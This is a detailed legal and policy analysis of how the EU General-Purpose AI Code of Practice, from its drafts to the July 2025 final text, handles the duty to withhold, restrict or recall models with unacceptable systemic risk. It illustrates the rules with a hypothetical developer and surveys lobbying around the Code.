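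The wording is looser for a model already on sale. The company must "restrict the making available, withdraw, or recall a model from the market", or "otherwise address the systemic risks". The last option could allow the company to improve a filter or change the model's behaviour while customers continue to use it. This is sensible where a small repair would solve the problem, since withdrawing a widely used model can itself cause harm. But the Measure does not reserve withdrawal or recall for any particular level of danger, or set a deadline for the repair.

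The draft also leaves unclear whether the company may keep supplying the model in the meantime. The new round of analysis must come before the company proceeds with the "first or ongoing making available" of the model. The word "ongoing" implies that continued supply needs a fresh decision, so a strict reader could conclude that supply must stop until then. A company could answer that this requirement begins only "once" it has taken its corrective steps.

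The third draft drops the second draft's term "de-deploying" and splits its content between two Measures. Measure II.1.2 requires the Framework to detail the steps for ceasing to develop, supply or use a model and for falling back on another. Measure II.5.2 uses the product-law terms "withdraw" and "recall". The planning duty in Measure II.1.2 still has an exception for supplying openly released models, but Measure II.5.2 does not. The provider of a downloadable model would therefore have to respond to an unacceptable risk, but might not have planned how to stop supplying the model. It could take down the files, or use the option to "otherwise address" the risk by giving others tools to defend against misuse, one of the possible mitigations listed in Measure II.6.1.

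The second draft only required a Framework to explain whether and how a company would release its models in stages. Measure II.5.3 of the third draft requires the company to release them in stages, although the words "best efforts" and "as necessary" leave it considerable discretion. Its examples are largely the same as the second draft's.

The duty to disclose outside input stays much the same. Measure II.1.4, like Measure 13.4 of the second draft, requires a company to disclose if and when outsiders have input into its decisions, but not to seek that input. Proposed explanatory text confirms that the disclosure covers the presence of outside input and, "by default", its absence. The third draft adds that if a company needs an independent assessor under Measure II.11.1 and cannot find a qualified one, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

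### Stopping during training

Neither list of options in Measure II.5.2 mentions stopping development. Measure II.2.2 goes further by requiring companies to assess, at each training milestone set before training starts, whether the model could foreseeably reach a risk tier that lacks adequate mitigations by the next milestone. If so, the company must "ensure that such mitigations will be in place" before the model reaches the tier.

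The drafters' example for cyber offence shows how this could force a stop. Before a model reaches that tier, the company needs security that meets SL4, a level on a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting models against theft. According to the example, such security does "not yet exist". A company that adopted this tier and foresaw that further training would take its model there could not have the security in place in time, so it would have to pause or change the training to keep the model below the tier. In the second draft, a company in this position had to collect more evidence before passing the next milestone, but Measure 6.2 did not require the safeguards to be ready before the next stage of training.

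Measure II.2.2 also requires companies to have procedures for detecting substantial changes in risk that "warrant pausing development" for further assessment. These could include automated tests that run throughout training. The draft does not specify how large the change must be or how long the pause should last, so companies would have to judge both.

### Why the KPIs disappeared

The drafters removed all key performance indicators (KPIs) from the third draft and advised readers not to expect any in the final Code. They wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". In their notes on six of the Measures for risk analysis, they explained that they removed the KPIs because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target while defeating its purpose.

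Two KPIs in the second draft show the problem. One counted the kinds of evidence in a Model Report that did not depend on access to the model, with a target of two for the highest risk tier. A company could meet this target with a superficial literature review and a short market analysis. The other measured the share of tests that were state of the art, with a target of 80% for the highest tier. A company that used four modern tests and two older ones would score 67%, but could raise this to 100% by leaving out the older tests, even if they provided useful evidence. The drafters also noted that some readers had mistakenly thought the KPIs on internal responsibilities were compulsory.

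The second draft had no KPI for Commitment 9 or 13, so removing the KPIs did not eliminate any measure of how often or how well companies stopped. Such a measure would be hard to design. For example, a target for the number of models withheld would make little sense, because a company that planned well might never have to withhold one.

Some of the removed KPIs would still have helped to check the provision indirectly. Those proposed for Commitment 15 tracked whether an assessment found that a company had followed its Framework, whether the company resolved the concerns raised, and whether an external auditor reached a positive result. The drafters also removed the adherence assessment itself, which the second draft had scheduled for six months after release. Companies in particular had objected that the assessment created too much paperwork.

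Commitment II.8 contains the sharpened reporting requirements. In the second draft, a Model Report could justify a release by showing that mitigations kept the risk below the unacceptable tier, but this was only one option. Measure II.8.2 of the third draft requires a similar justification. The report must give a clear chain of reasoning that the risk is acceptable and explain the safety margin. The AI Office could compare this reasoning with the company's criteria and look for gaps. But the report no longer has to cover everything behind the decision. The drafters narrowed it to the adequacy of mitigations after hearing that many factors influence a release, so the report might not mention commercial pressure on the board.

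Within four weeks of notifying the Office that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, the company must also assess whether its Framework is adequate for that model. It must send the assessment to the Office within five business days of completing it. The assessment includes any forecasts of the risk tiers the model will reach and known plans for deciding whether its risks are acceptable. If the assessment forecast an unacceptable tier and the later Model Report found the risk acceptable, the Office could ask the company to explain the change.

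After release, checks depend more on the company. It must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that a material change has undermined its case for acceptable risk. The update must assess whether the company has followed its Framework "since the previous Model Report", a period that may begin after the original decision to release. The third draft drops the second draft's six-monthly re-evaluations and requires a general review of the Framework every 12 months instead of every six, unless a material change requires one sooner.

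The public would have had less information than the AI Office. The draft no longer required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports unless publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

These changes made the withholding provision easier to check when a company releases a model and harder to check afterwards. The missing KPIs have little to do with this. The loss of fixed dates matters more, because a company that fails to notice a growing risk, or prefers not to look for it, has no reason to write the update that would reveal the failure.

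### Whether the duty to stop became stronger

On its wording, the third draft contains a stronger duty to stop than the second. The difference is clearest when a company discovers a danger. Suppose a model has been on sale for three months when researchers publish a way around its filters. The company runs new tests and concludes that the model now gives unacceptable help with biological weapons. Commitment 13 of the second draft required the company to have described a process for taking the model out of service, but whether it had to use that process depended on the wording of its Framework. Measure II.5.2 of the third draft requires the company to reduce the risk, whatever its Framework contains, and then analyse the risk again.

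The third draft can also reasonably be read as weakening the commitment. The second draft had companies write conditions under which work "will not proceed", while the third draft's main commitment only requires that the comparison of risks with the acceptance criteria "inform" the decision. The third draft also drops Measure 13.1's requirement of a stopping condition for risks that were below the unacceptable level but badly mitigated. Under Measure II.5.1, a company in that position only has to determine whether more mitigation is warranted, and it may conclude that none is. For models already on the market, a company can comply without withdrawing anything, because it may "otherwise address" the risk.

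These points narrow the duty, but the second draft's firmer language only covered what companies should write in their Frameworks, and the third draft keeps "will not proceed" in Measure II.1.2. The third draft adds most for a model not yet on the market, because Measure II.5.2 bars the company from releasing it while its own analysis shows an unacceptable risk. It adds less for the model with the broken filters, because the company has to repair it but could argue that customers may keep using it until the repair is ready.

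## The final text, July 2025: proceed only if the risk is acceptable

Under the final Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. In the third draft, this determination only had to "inform" the decision. Commitment 4 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to deciding whether to proceed "based on" the determination. Measure 4.1 covers how a company makes the determination, and Measure 4.2 covers what it must do with the result.

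### What Measure 4.2 requires

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". A board can therefore no longer approve a model that it acknowledges fails the company's criteria. The rule doesn't require a company to release a model that meets the criteria.

A company may proceed only if it finds, by the method in Measure 4.1, that the risk is acceptable. If it follows the method carefully but wrongly finds the risk acceptable, it has still met this condition. A company must also wait if its assessment is unfinished or inconclusive, because the rest of the Measure applies whenever risks "are not determined to be acceptable". The final text is therefore stricter about doubtful cases than the third draft, in which the duty to correct a risk began when the company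 found it unacceptable.

The rule also covers models used inside a company. The glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a company that gives a new model to its own engineers is using it. Some doubt remains about models that a company never intends to sell, because the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's.

Read literally, the ban on proceeding with development would rule out one of the Code's own examples of a mitigation. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the company must add mitigations, such as fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning is itself development. The sensible reading is that the company must stop work that adds to the risk and may continue work that reduces it. This reading also fits the Code's purpose of reducing systemic risks.

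If the determination isn't favourable, the company must take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. In particular, it must do all of the following:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
2. implement safety mitigations, security mitigations or both
3. identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new determination

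The words "as necessary" apply only to the market steps. A company always has to add mitigations and reassess the model, and has to take whichever market step the situation calls for. The most natural test of necessity is the paragraph's stated purpose of ensuring that the risks are and will remain acceptable. A restriction, such as the changes to licences or usage rules that the Code gives as examples, is enough if it achieves this. Otherwise, the company has to withdraw or recall the model. The wording closely parallels Article 93 of the Act, which sets out what the Commission may request of a provider.

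The third draft let a company with a dangerous model on sale "otherwise address" the risk, and the final text drops this option. A company that can repair a filter within a day could still argue that no market step, such as withdrawal or recall, is "necessary". The Measure's opening sentence weakens that argument. Each supply of a model in the course of business counts as making it available, so a company that continues to serve customers is proceeding and needs a favourable determination to do so. The third draft made this explicit by referring to "first or ongoing" availability. The final Measure omits "ongoing", but withdrawal and recall only make sense for models already on sale, so the rule must cover them. The Measure sets no deadline, so it remains unclear how quickly the company has to act.

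### Risks that will soon be unacceptable

The same duties apply when risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable", so a company must act when it can see that its next assessment is unlikely to find the risks acceptable.

Several parts of the Code should help a company anticipate this. Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other providers. Under Measure 1.2, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life, which it might set by elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. After release, it monitors the model for changes in use and for ways around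 its safeguards.

The third draft tied this duty to training milestones. The final rule drops that link but covers more situations, including a released model whose safeguards are becoming less effective.

The Code doesn't define "soon". One workable reading is that it depends on how long a company needs to respond. If the security required at the next tier takes four months to build, and the model will probably reach that tier in three, the company has to slow down or change the training now. The word "reasonably" sets the standard by what a careful company would have foreseen, so a company that avoided running the tests couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse.

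### How a company decides what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the company describes and justifies in its Framework how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, it normally defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what the model can do, although the company may add other factors, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of the risk. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

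Tiers are compulsory for the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
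- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. For these, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so in practice it has more freedom over how it judges discrimination than over how it judges cyberattacks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise between people who wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. It also points out that the four specified risks barely mention those rights outside harmful manipulation.

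Unlike the second and third drafts, the final text does not require a tier of unacceptable risk, only a tier that the model hasn't reached. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists "unacceptable risk thresholds" among the Code's requirements, but Measure 4.1 does not require them.

The new condition requires a company to always have a tier that its current model has not reached, so it must add a tier if a model reaches the top one. But a tier can be just the point at which the company adds more safeguards. A Framework could therefore contain five tiers for biological risk, each with its own list of mitigations, and no level at which the company would refuse to release a model however strong its safeguards were.

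The requirement to justify the criteria partly makes up for this. The company must explain how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk is acceptable. "Ensures" is a demanding word, and a company that set its only unreached tier at the collapse of civilisation would struggle to explain how this ensured that the risk of smaller disasters was acceptable. However, the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so the company also chooses the standard its criteria must meet.

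The Code gives little help with that choice. The law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final text had less detail about what a Framework should contain than earlier versions did, and relied more on general principles. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office to keep supplementing the Code with guidance on compliance. A company has to interpret the chapter in line with any such guidance on the Act, so the AI Office could narrow the range of acceptable tiers without a new Code.

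According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the main safeguard is that companies must set their own level of acceptable risk in advance, which should prevent them from adjusting it to suit a particular release. The timing rules only partly support this. A company has until two weeks before release to approve its Framework, and by then it may already have most of its test results. It can also update the Framework later without the AI Office's consent, as long as it records how and why it changed the document. Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid a company from loosening a tier after seeing a bad result.

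#### Overall risk and the safety margin

A company must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The risks may also reinforce one another, since a model that is good at deceiving people can help a criminal steal the passwords needed for a cyberattack.

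The Measure doesn't explain how to combine the risks, and companies have few existing methods to copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often lack explicit criteria for the aggregate. A company could comply with a simple rule, such as treating the overall risk as unacceptable if three of the four risks are within their safety margins, but it would have to justify the rule.

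The company must also build a safety margin into each decision about whether the risk is acceptable, as in the earlier drafts. The final text requires the margin to allow for changes in the sources of the risk, errors in the assessment, and the possibility that someone circumvents, disables or subverts the mitigations.

The second draft's Measure 10.10 specified a "considerable" margin, while the final Measure specifies an "appropriate" one. The second draft's list covered undetected abilities, improvements after deployment and general uncertainty in the evidence, but did not specifically name the failure of mitigations. The final list does, which makes it better suited to models that are safe only because of their safeguards. The Code still does not set a minimum size for the margin, so two companies with identical test results could apply very different margins.

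### One model through the procedure

In a hypothetical example of how these rules work together, a company called Arden is training a model called Arden-3. Arden's Framework has a biological risk tier, Tier 2, for models that could give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known pathogen. Arden tests for this with a set of laboratory planning tasks. The threshold for Tier 2 is a score of 60%, but Arden applies a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats a model that scores 50% as having reached the tier.

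The Framework allows the release of a Tier 2 model only if specialists testing its safeguards get forbidden help in no more than 5% of their attempts. Arden applies a margin of two percentage points, which lowers this limit to 3%.

| Point in the model's life | Result | What Measure 4.2 requires | The company's choice that decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Scores of 28% and then 41% at the last two checkpoints | Ensure the risk will remain acceptable before continuing | The margin, and how Arden reads "soon" |
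| Before release, without safeguards | Score of 54% | Hold the model and add mitigations | The 60% line for Tier 2 |
| Before release, with a first set of safeguards | 11% of attacks succeed | Keep holding the model | The 5% limit |
| Before release, with better safeguards | 2% of attacks succeed | Nothing further, if all other risks and the overall risk are acceptable | The 5% limit and its margin |
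| Three months after release | A new jailbreak succeeds in 70% of attempts | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then mitigate and reassess | The rule that Tier 2 models need working safeguards |

Arden's duties begin during training. The score rose by 13 points between checkpoints, and a similar rise would take the model to 54%, so a careful company would expect the next assessment to put it in Tier 2. Arden can continue training only if it has adequate protection in place, particularly against theft of the model, and must pause if it doesn't.

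The model's score of 54% before release is below 60%, so without the margin Arden could have placed it in a lower tier. The margin requires Arden to withhold it. Arden adds filters on user inputs and model outputs, and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It must then test these mitigations. Under Appendix 3.3, the depth of testing depends on how much the decision relies on them. Here it relies on them completely, so a quick test would not be enough.

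Arden must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to or safer than one that already qualifies as safe, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If Arden used the second exception, it would have to account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, perhaps with a wider margin.

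Once the better safeguards pass, Arden repeats the risk analysis and determination, although it can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still valid. It finds the risk acceptable and offers the model through an API. One customer, a drug company, also runs a copy on its own servers under contract.

Then researchers publish a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Under the rule on foreseeable risks, the duties in Measure 4.2 apply as soon as a quick test confirms the researchers' result, because Arden can then foresee that a new assessment will find the risk unacceptable. Arden cannot keep relying on its original finding while it completes that assessment, which could take weeks.

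The right market step depends on what would make the risk acceptable. Arden could restrict the model to a few hundred laboratories it has vetted and move other customers to an older model. This would be enough if its assessment showed the restricted version was safe. If the jailbreak also worked through stolen laboratory accounts, and Arden couldn't prevent this, it would have to withdraw the model completely. It would also have to deal with the drug company's copy, which shutting down the API wouldn't affect. Arden might have to recall that copy by having the company return it or switch it off. Arden can restore access once new safeguards bring the success rate of attacks back to an acceptable level.

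Now suppose Arden had set the Tier 2 threshold at 80%, with the same ten-point margin. The score of 54% would fall well short, and Arden could release the model without special safeguards. The jailbreak wouldn't matter under the biological criteria, because those criteria wouldn't have relied on safeguards. Measure 4.2 would never require Arden to hold, restrict or withdraw the model, even though the model, the tests and the danger would be the same. The AI Office could still ask how an 80% threshold ensures that the biological risk is acceptable, or whether it belongs in a "state-of-the-art" Framework. But, as under the second draft, a lenient threshold would be harder to challenge than a breach of the company's own criteria.

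### What the AI Office learns about the decision

Commitment 7 requires Arden to prepare a Model Report before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, Arden must use the report to justify the finding that the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and to state when that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how Arden made its decision, including whether outside actors had input, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings informed the decision.

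Arden's justification would rest on the 2% success rate of attacks. Arden would have to state that the justification would no longer hold if a jailbreak raised the rate above 3%. Arden could then hardly claim that the published jailbreak left the justification intact, because it had named such an event in advance.

The description of the decision should also show who made it. Measure 4.2 doesn't name a decision-maker, but under Measure 8.1 the company must define responsibility for systemic risks at every level. In one arrangement that the Code presumes adequate, the executive who monitors how the company manages these risks is not also responsible for research or products. If the report showed that the head of product had overruled that executive, the AI Office would have reason to examine the determination more closely.

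As evidence, the company must include in the report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks at full capabilities. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It may redact the copy it gives the AI Office only where national security laws require it.

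The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, unless the company uses a 15-business-day extension. A company that uses the extension must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results. The AI Office could therefore read on the day of release why Arden considers the model safe, but have to wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

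The final text brings back a fixed schedule that the third draft had dropped. For its most capable models on the market, a company must update the Model Report at least every six months, after a new full assessment. A model is exempt if its capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

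A weakness of the last exception is that a company could reduce its checks on a new model by comparing it with an old one that it had never fully assessed under the Code. A model can serve as the safe reference if it went on the market before the Code's publication, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the procedure in Measure 4.1.

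Arden would also have to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" after the jailbreak, because the jailbreak materially undermined its justification. If a deliberate change to a model, such as giving it new tools, requires an update, the company must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change.

As under the second draft, the AI Office may never receive a Model Report for a model the company held back. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and provide the information on request, but the AI Office would first have to know there was something to ask about.

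The public is entitled to less information, because the final text keeps the third draft's limit on publication and requires only summaries. CSET criticised this limit, saying it "significantly reduces" public scrutiny. Outsiders trying to check whether Arden had followed its own criteria might not know what those criteria were.

### Models that anyone can download

Arden could restrict its model after release because most customers used it through Arden's servers. If Arden had published the model's weights, every user could have kept a copy that Arden could not switch off.

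The second and third drafts required signatories to plan for taking a model out of service, with an exception for openly released models. The final text dropped this express planning duty entirely. Under Measure 4.2, all signatories must still withdraw or recall a model as necessary, with no exception for open models.

For an open model, the available steps achieve little. Taking down the files does not affect existing copies, and a person planning an attack will ignore a change to the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, concludes that such models "cannot be contained" after release, and that others can fine-tune or repurpose them to bypass their safeguards. The company's duty to monitor the model may also end while copies are still in use, because the glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the company retires the model from the market.

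It is unclear what the Code expects of a company whose open model turns out to be dangerous. Measure 4.2 requires the company to ensure that the risks are and will remain acceptable, which may be impossible. The company could argue that it only has to take "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for their purpose, and that a measure which cannot work is not suitable. On this view, it would comply by doing everything it still could. On a stricter reading, the company broke its commitment earlier, when it judged the risk acceptable without taking into account that it could never reverse the release.

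The stricter reading fits the rest of the Code better. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code also lists the release strategy, and how easily others can remove a model's safeguards, as possible sources of systemic risk. The safety margin must cover later improvements in capability and the failure of mitigations. For an open model, that margin has to be enough for as long as people keep copies, and the company can't correct it if it proves too small.

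A company should therefore judge an open release as if its safeguards were gone. Arden's filters run on its servers, so a downloaded copy of Arden-3 would not have them. The copy would include the refusal training, but a skilled user could remove it with further training. The 2% success rate of attacks would then mean very little, and the relevant figure would be the 54% that the model scored without safeguards. Under Arden's criteria, that score puts the model in Tier 2 and rules out publishing the weights, although Arden could still sell access to the same model through an API.

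Arden could instead filter dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability, and then test whether users could easily restore it. It could also start with API access, since the Code's examples of mitigations include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". *Beyond the Binary* similarly recommends releasing models in tiers. A few months of API-only access might have exposed the jailbreak while Arden could still respond. But a staged release only postpones the final decision, and Arden would need to test separately for attacks that involve altering the weights before publishing them.

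Developers of open models can object that this standard is too strict because Commitment 4 makes no express allowance for the benefits of openness. *Beyond the Binary* itself notes that open models support research and broaden access to powerful tools. A company could still consider these benefits when it decides how much risk to accept. A developer could also argue that its model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available for download. The Code includes a version of this argument for security, since it exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. Commitment 4 has no such exemption, so the developer would have to include the argument in its acceptance criteria and defend it before publishing the weights.

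## What companies and civil-society groups asked for

Companies, campaign groups and governments all pressed for changes to the Code between November 2024 and July 2025, but little of what they published concerned the withholding provision. They argued mostly about copyright, testing by outsiders, disclosure and the list of risks. The public record on the provision is thin partly because much of the exchange was private. The survey form that ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, completed on the first draft included a promise of confidentiality, so a company that said nothing in public may well have objected to the provision in its response.

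### How participants reached the drafters

The AI Office asked for written comments before the first draft and after each draft. The opening call, which closed on 18 September 2024, drew over 400 contributions, according to CSIS, and the first draft drew 354. Respondents had two weeks to comment on the whole first draft. They rated each Measure and Sub-Measure on a four-step scale, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and explained their rating. Each answer on the withholding provision was limited to 500 characters, or about 80 words. Participants had 19 days, until 30 March 2025, to comment on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

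Participants could also join the working groups. About 1,000 people attended the opening plenary in September 2024. According to CSIS, more than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from companies that provide models. Model providers also had their own workshops, where they could discuss with the AI Office whether the proposed measures were feasible. CSIS predicted in 2024 that the frankest discussions would happen in these workshops, which might make the other groups matter less.

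*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, mainly criticised the workshops. Euronews (2025) reported its publication on 30 April. According to the investigation, 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to circulate them.

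Working-group participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and vote on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, recalled that officials then told them only minor changes were possible.

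Google made the opposite complaint in a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The CSIS figures show that this was true by headcount, but a provider in a small workshop can explain its objections at length, while a campaigner in a crowded plenary may not get to ask a question. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, though the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access.

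Holding workshops with providers made practical sense, because companies that train these models know best how long a test takes or what a security measure costs. The lack of minutes is harder to defend, since nobody outside the room could check or answer what providers claimed. Much of the investigation relies on anonymous sources, and both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, but the drafters confirmed that the workshops mattered. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed provider workshops, working groups and the survey as their sources of feedback, and wrote that earlier feedback had led to "substantial changes".

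The investigators also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, so they could have affected what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management consulted by the investigators, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

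The two groups took this complaint to the European Ombudsman in June, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). The Commission had not answered the investigators when they published. In early June, the groups said the Commission still had not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The drafters wrote the final withholding provision during this period.

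### The industry case that the Code went beyond the Act

Industry groups objected to every draft on much the same grounds, arguing that the Code should help companies comply with the AI Act but that the drafters were using it to add obligations. CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, such as compulsory third-party assessment. It warned that the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

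Google made similar points in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper on the second draft. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Google sent the paper to the federal finance ministry on 17 February 2025. In it, Google objected to third-party risk assessments, disclosure of trade secrets, copyright rules and KPIs that set "perverse incentives", but said nothing about decisions to withhold a model. However, Google had sent another German ministry a 102-page paper a month earlier, so the summary is not a reliable guide to everything the company wanted.

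After the third draft, CCIA Europe told Euronews (2025) that "serious issues remain" with copyright, transparency and external risk assessments. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, singled out compulsory third-party assessment before and after deployment. Twelve European digital associations called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step in an open letter covered in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. TechCrunch (2025) reported that Arthur Mensch, founder of the French model developer Mistral, said the company was struggling to find technical ways to comply with some of the Act's rules and was working with regulators to resolve this.

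The legal scholar Martin Ebers set out the argument most fully in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). The Code's purpose, he argued, is to clarify obligations the legislature has already created. EU case law does not let the Commission amend or supplement the underlying law when it approves a code through an implementing act. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, but does not require an outsider to do it. On his reading, a code that makes outside assessment compulsory therefore adds to the law, even if the requirement is sensible. The *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from eco, the German internet industry association, likewise relied on Recital 114 of the Act, which lets providers choose between internal and external testing.

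Ebers's examples were outside assessment and copyright, not withholding. His reasoning could extend to withholding, since Article 55 does not mention keeping a model off the market either, but it would be weaker there. A rule on outside assessment removes a choice that the Act expressly leaves to providers, whereas nothing in the Act gives them the choice to release a model whose systemic risks they have failed to mitigate.

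Large developers may have had a simpler reason not to contest the provision publicly. Many had already promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, and they would have found it awkward to argue that a commitment they had made voluntarily was an excessive burden. The Code would also let them set most of the criteria themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and on international promises they should already be keeping.

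In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). A Commission spokesman confirmed that the letter had arrived. The letter reportedly called the Code "excessively burdensome" (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes the rules at issue as covering transparency, risk mitigation and copyright. The withholding provision is a form of risk mitigation, but none of these reports connects the letter with it.

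In May, an AI Office official told Kroet (2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*) that US companies did not seem to have hardened their position after the change of government in Washington. When the final text came out in July, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) still called it a "disproportionate burden".

### What they said about decisions to release a model

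ACT made the most direct attack on the provision. In its response of 28 November 2024, it accepted that describing how a company decides on development and deployment was "generally helpful", but still asked the drafters to "entirely remove the Measure". Its reasons were as follows:

- A company could not list every reason for not proceeding unless it could "predict the future".
- The list would serve no purpose, because a failed risk assessment would already be a reason not to proceed.
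- Sub-Measure 14.3 implied that companies should seek the AI Office's input or permission, which the Act does not require.

The objection about prediction is partly right. Any list written in advance will miss some dangers, and a company might treat whatever is missing as permitted. But the first draft asked for conditions for withholding a model and did not require the list to be complete. A company can state, without predicting every other danger, that it will not release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent.

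In its argument about redundancy, ACT concedes the main principle, because it assumes that a company will not release a model that fails the risk assessment. But this requirement appeared only in Measure 14 of the first draft, so without that Measure companies would have had to infer the duty to stop.

The July text is close to the rule that ACT took for granted, and stricter than the Measure that ACT wanted to delete. There is no sign that ACT intended this. The rule covers so few companies that it would rarely have applied to ACT's members.

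ACT's strongest complaint was about permission, because the wording of Sub-Measure 14.3 was ambiguous about it. ACT also wanted to delete the rule requiring a company to give the AI Office the same report it uses for its own decision. It argued that companies should never have to give internal decision-making information to a government body, especially one with enforcement powers.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German lobbying register, is less hostile. It lists Commitment II.5, the third draft's withholding provision, among nine commitments it describes as "lengthy, overlapping, and convoluted". It asks for simplification but does not propose deleting the commitment or changing what a company must do when a risk is unacceptable.

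They did want to delete Measure II.9.2, under which a company assessed early on whether its Framework was adequate for a new model. They objected that training would usually be unfinished at that point, so the assessment would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". In their view, the promise to implement the Framework during development was enough to ensure that a company would respond to a serious risk. eco also questioned the timing, but mainly asked for a longer deadline.

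An early forecast will often be wrong, but without one the Office has to rely more on what the company writes once it has a finished product to sell.

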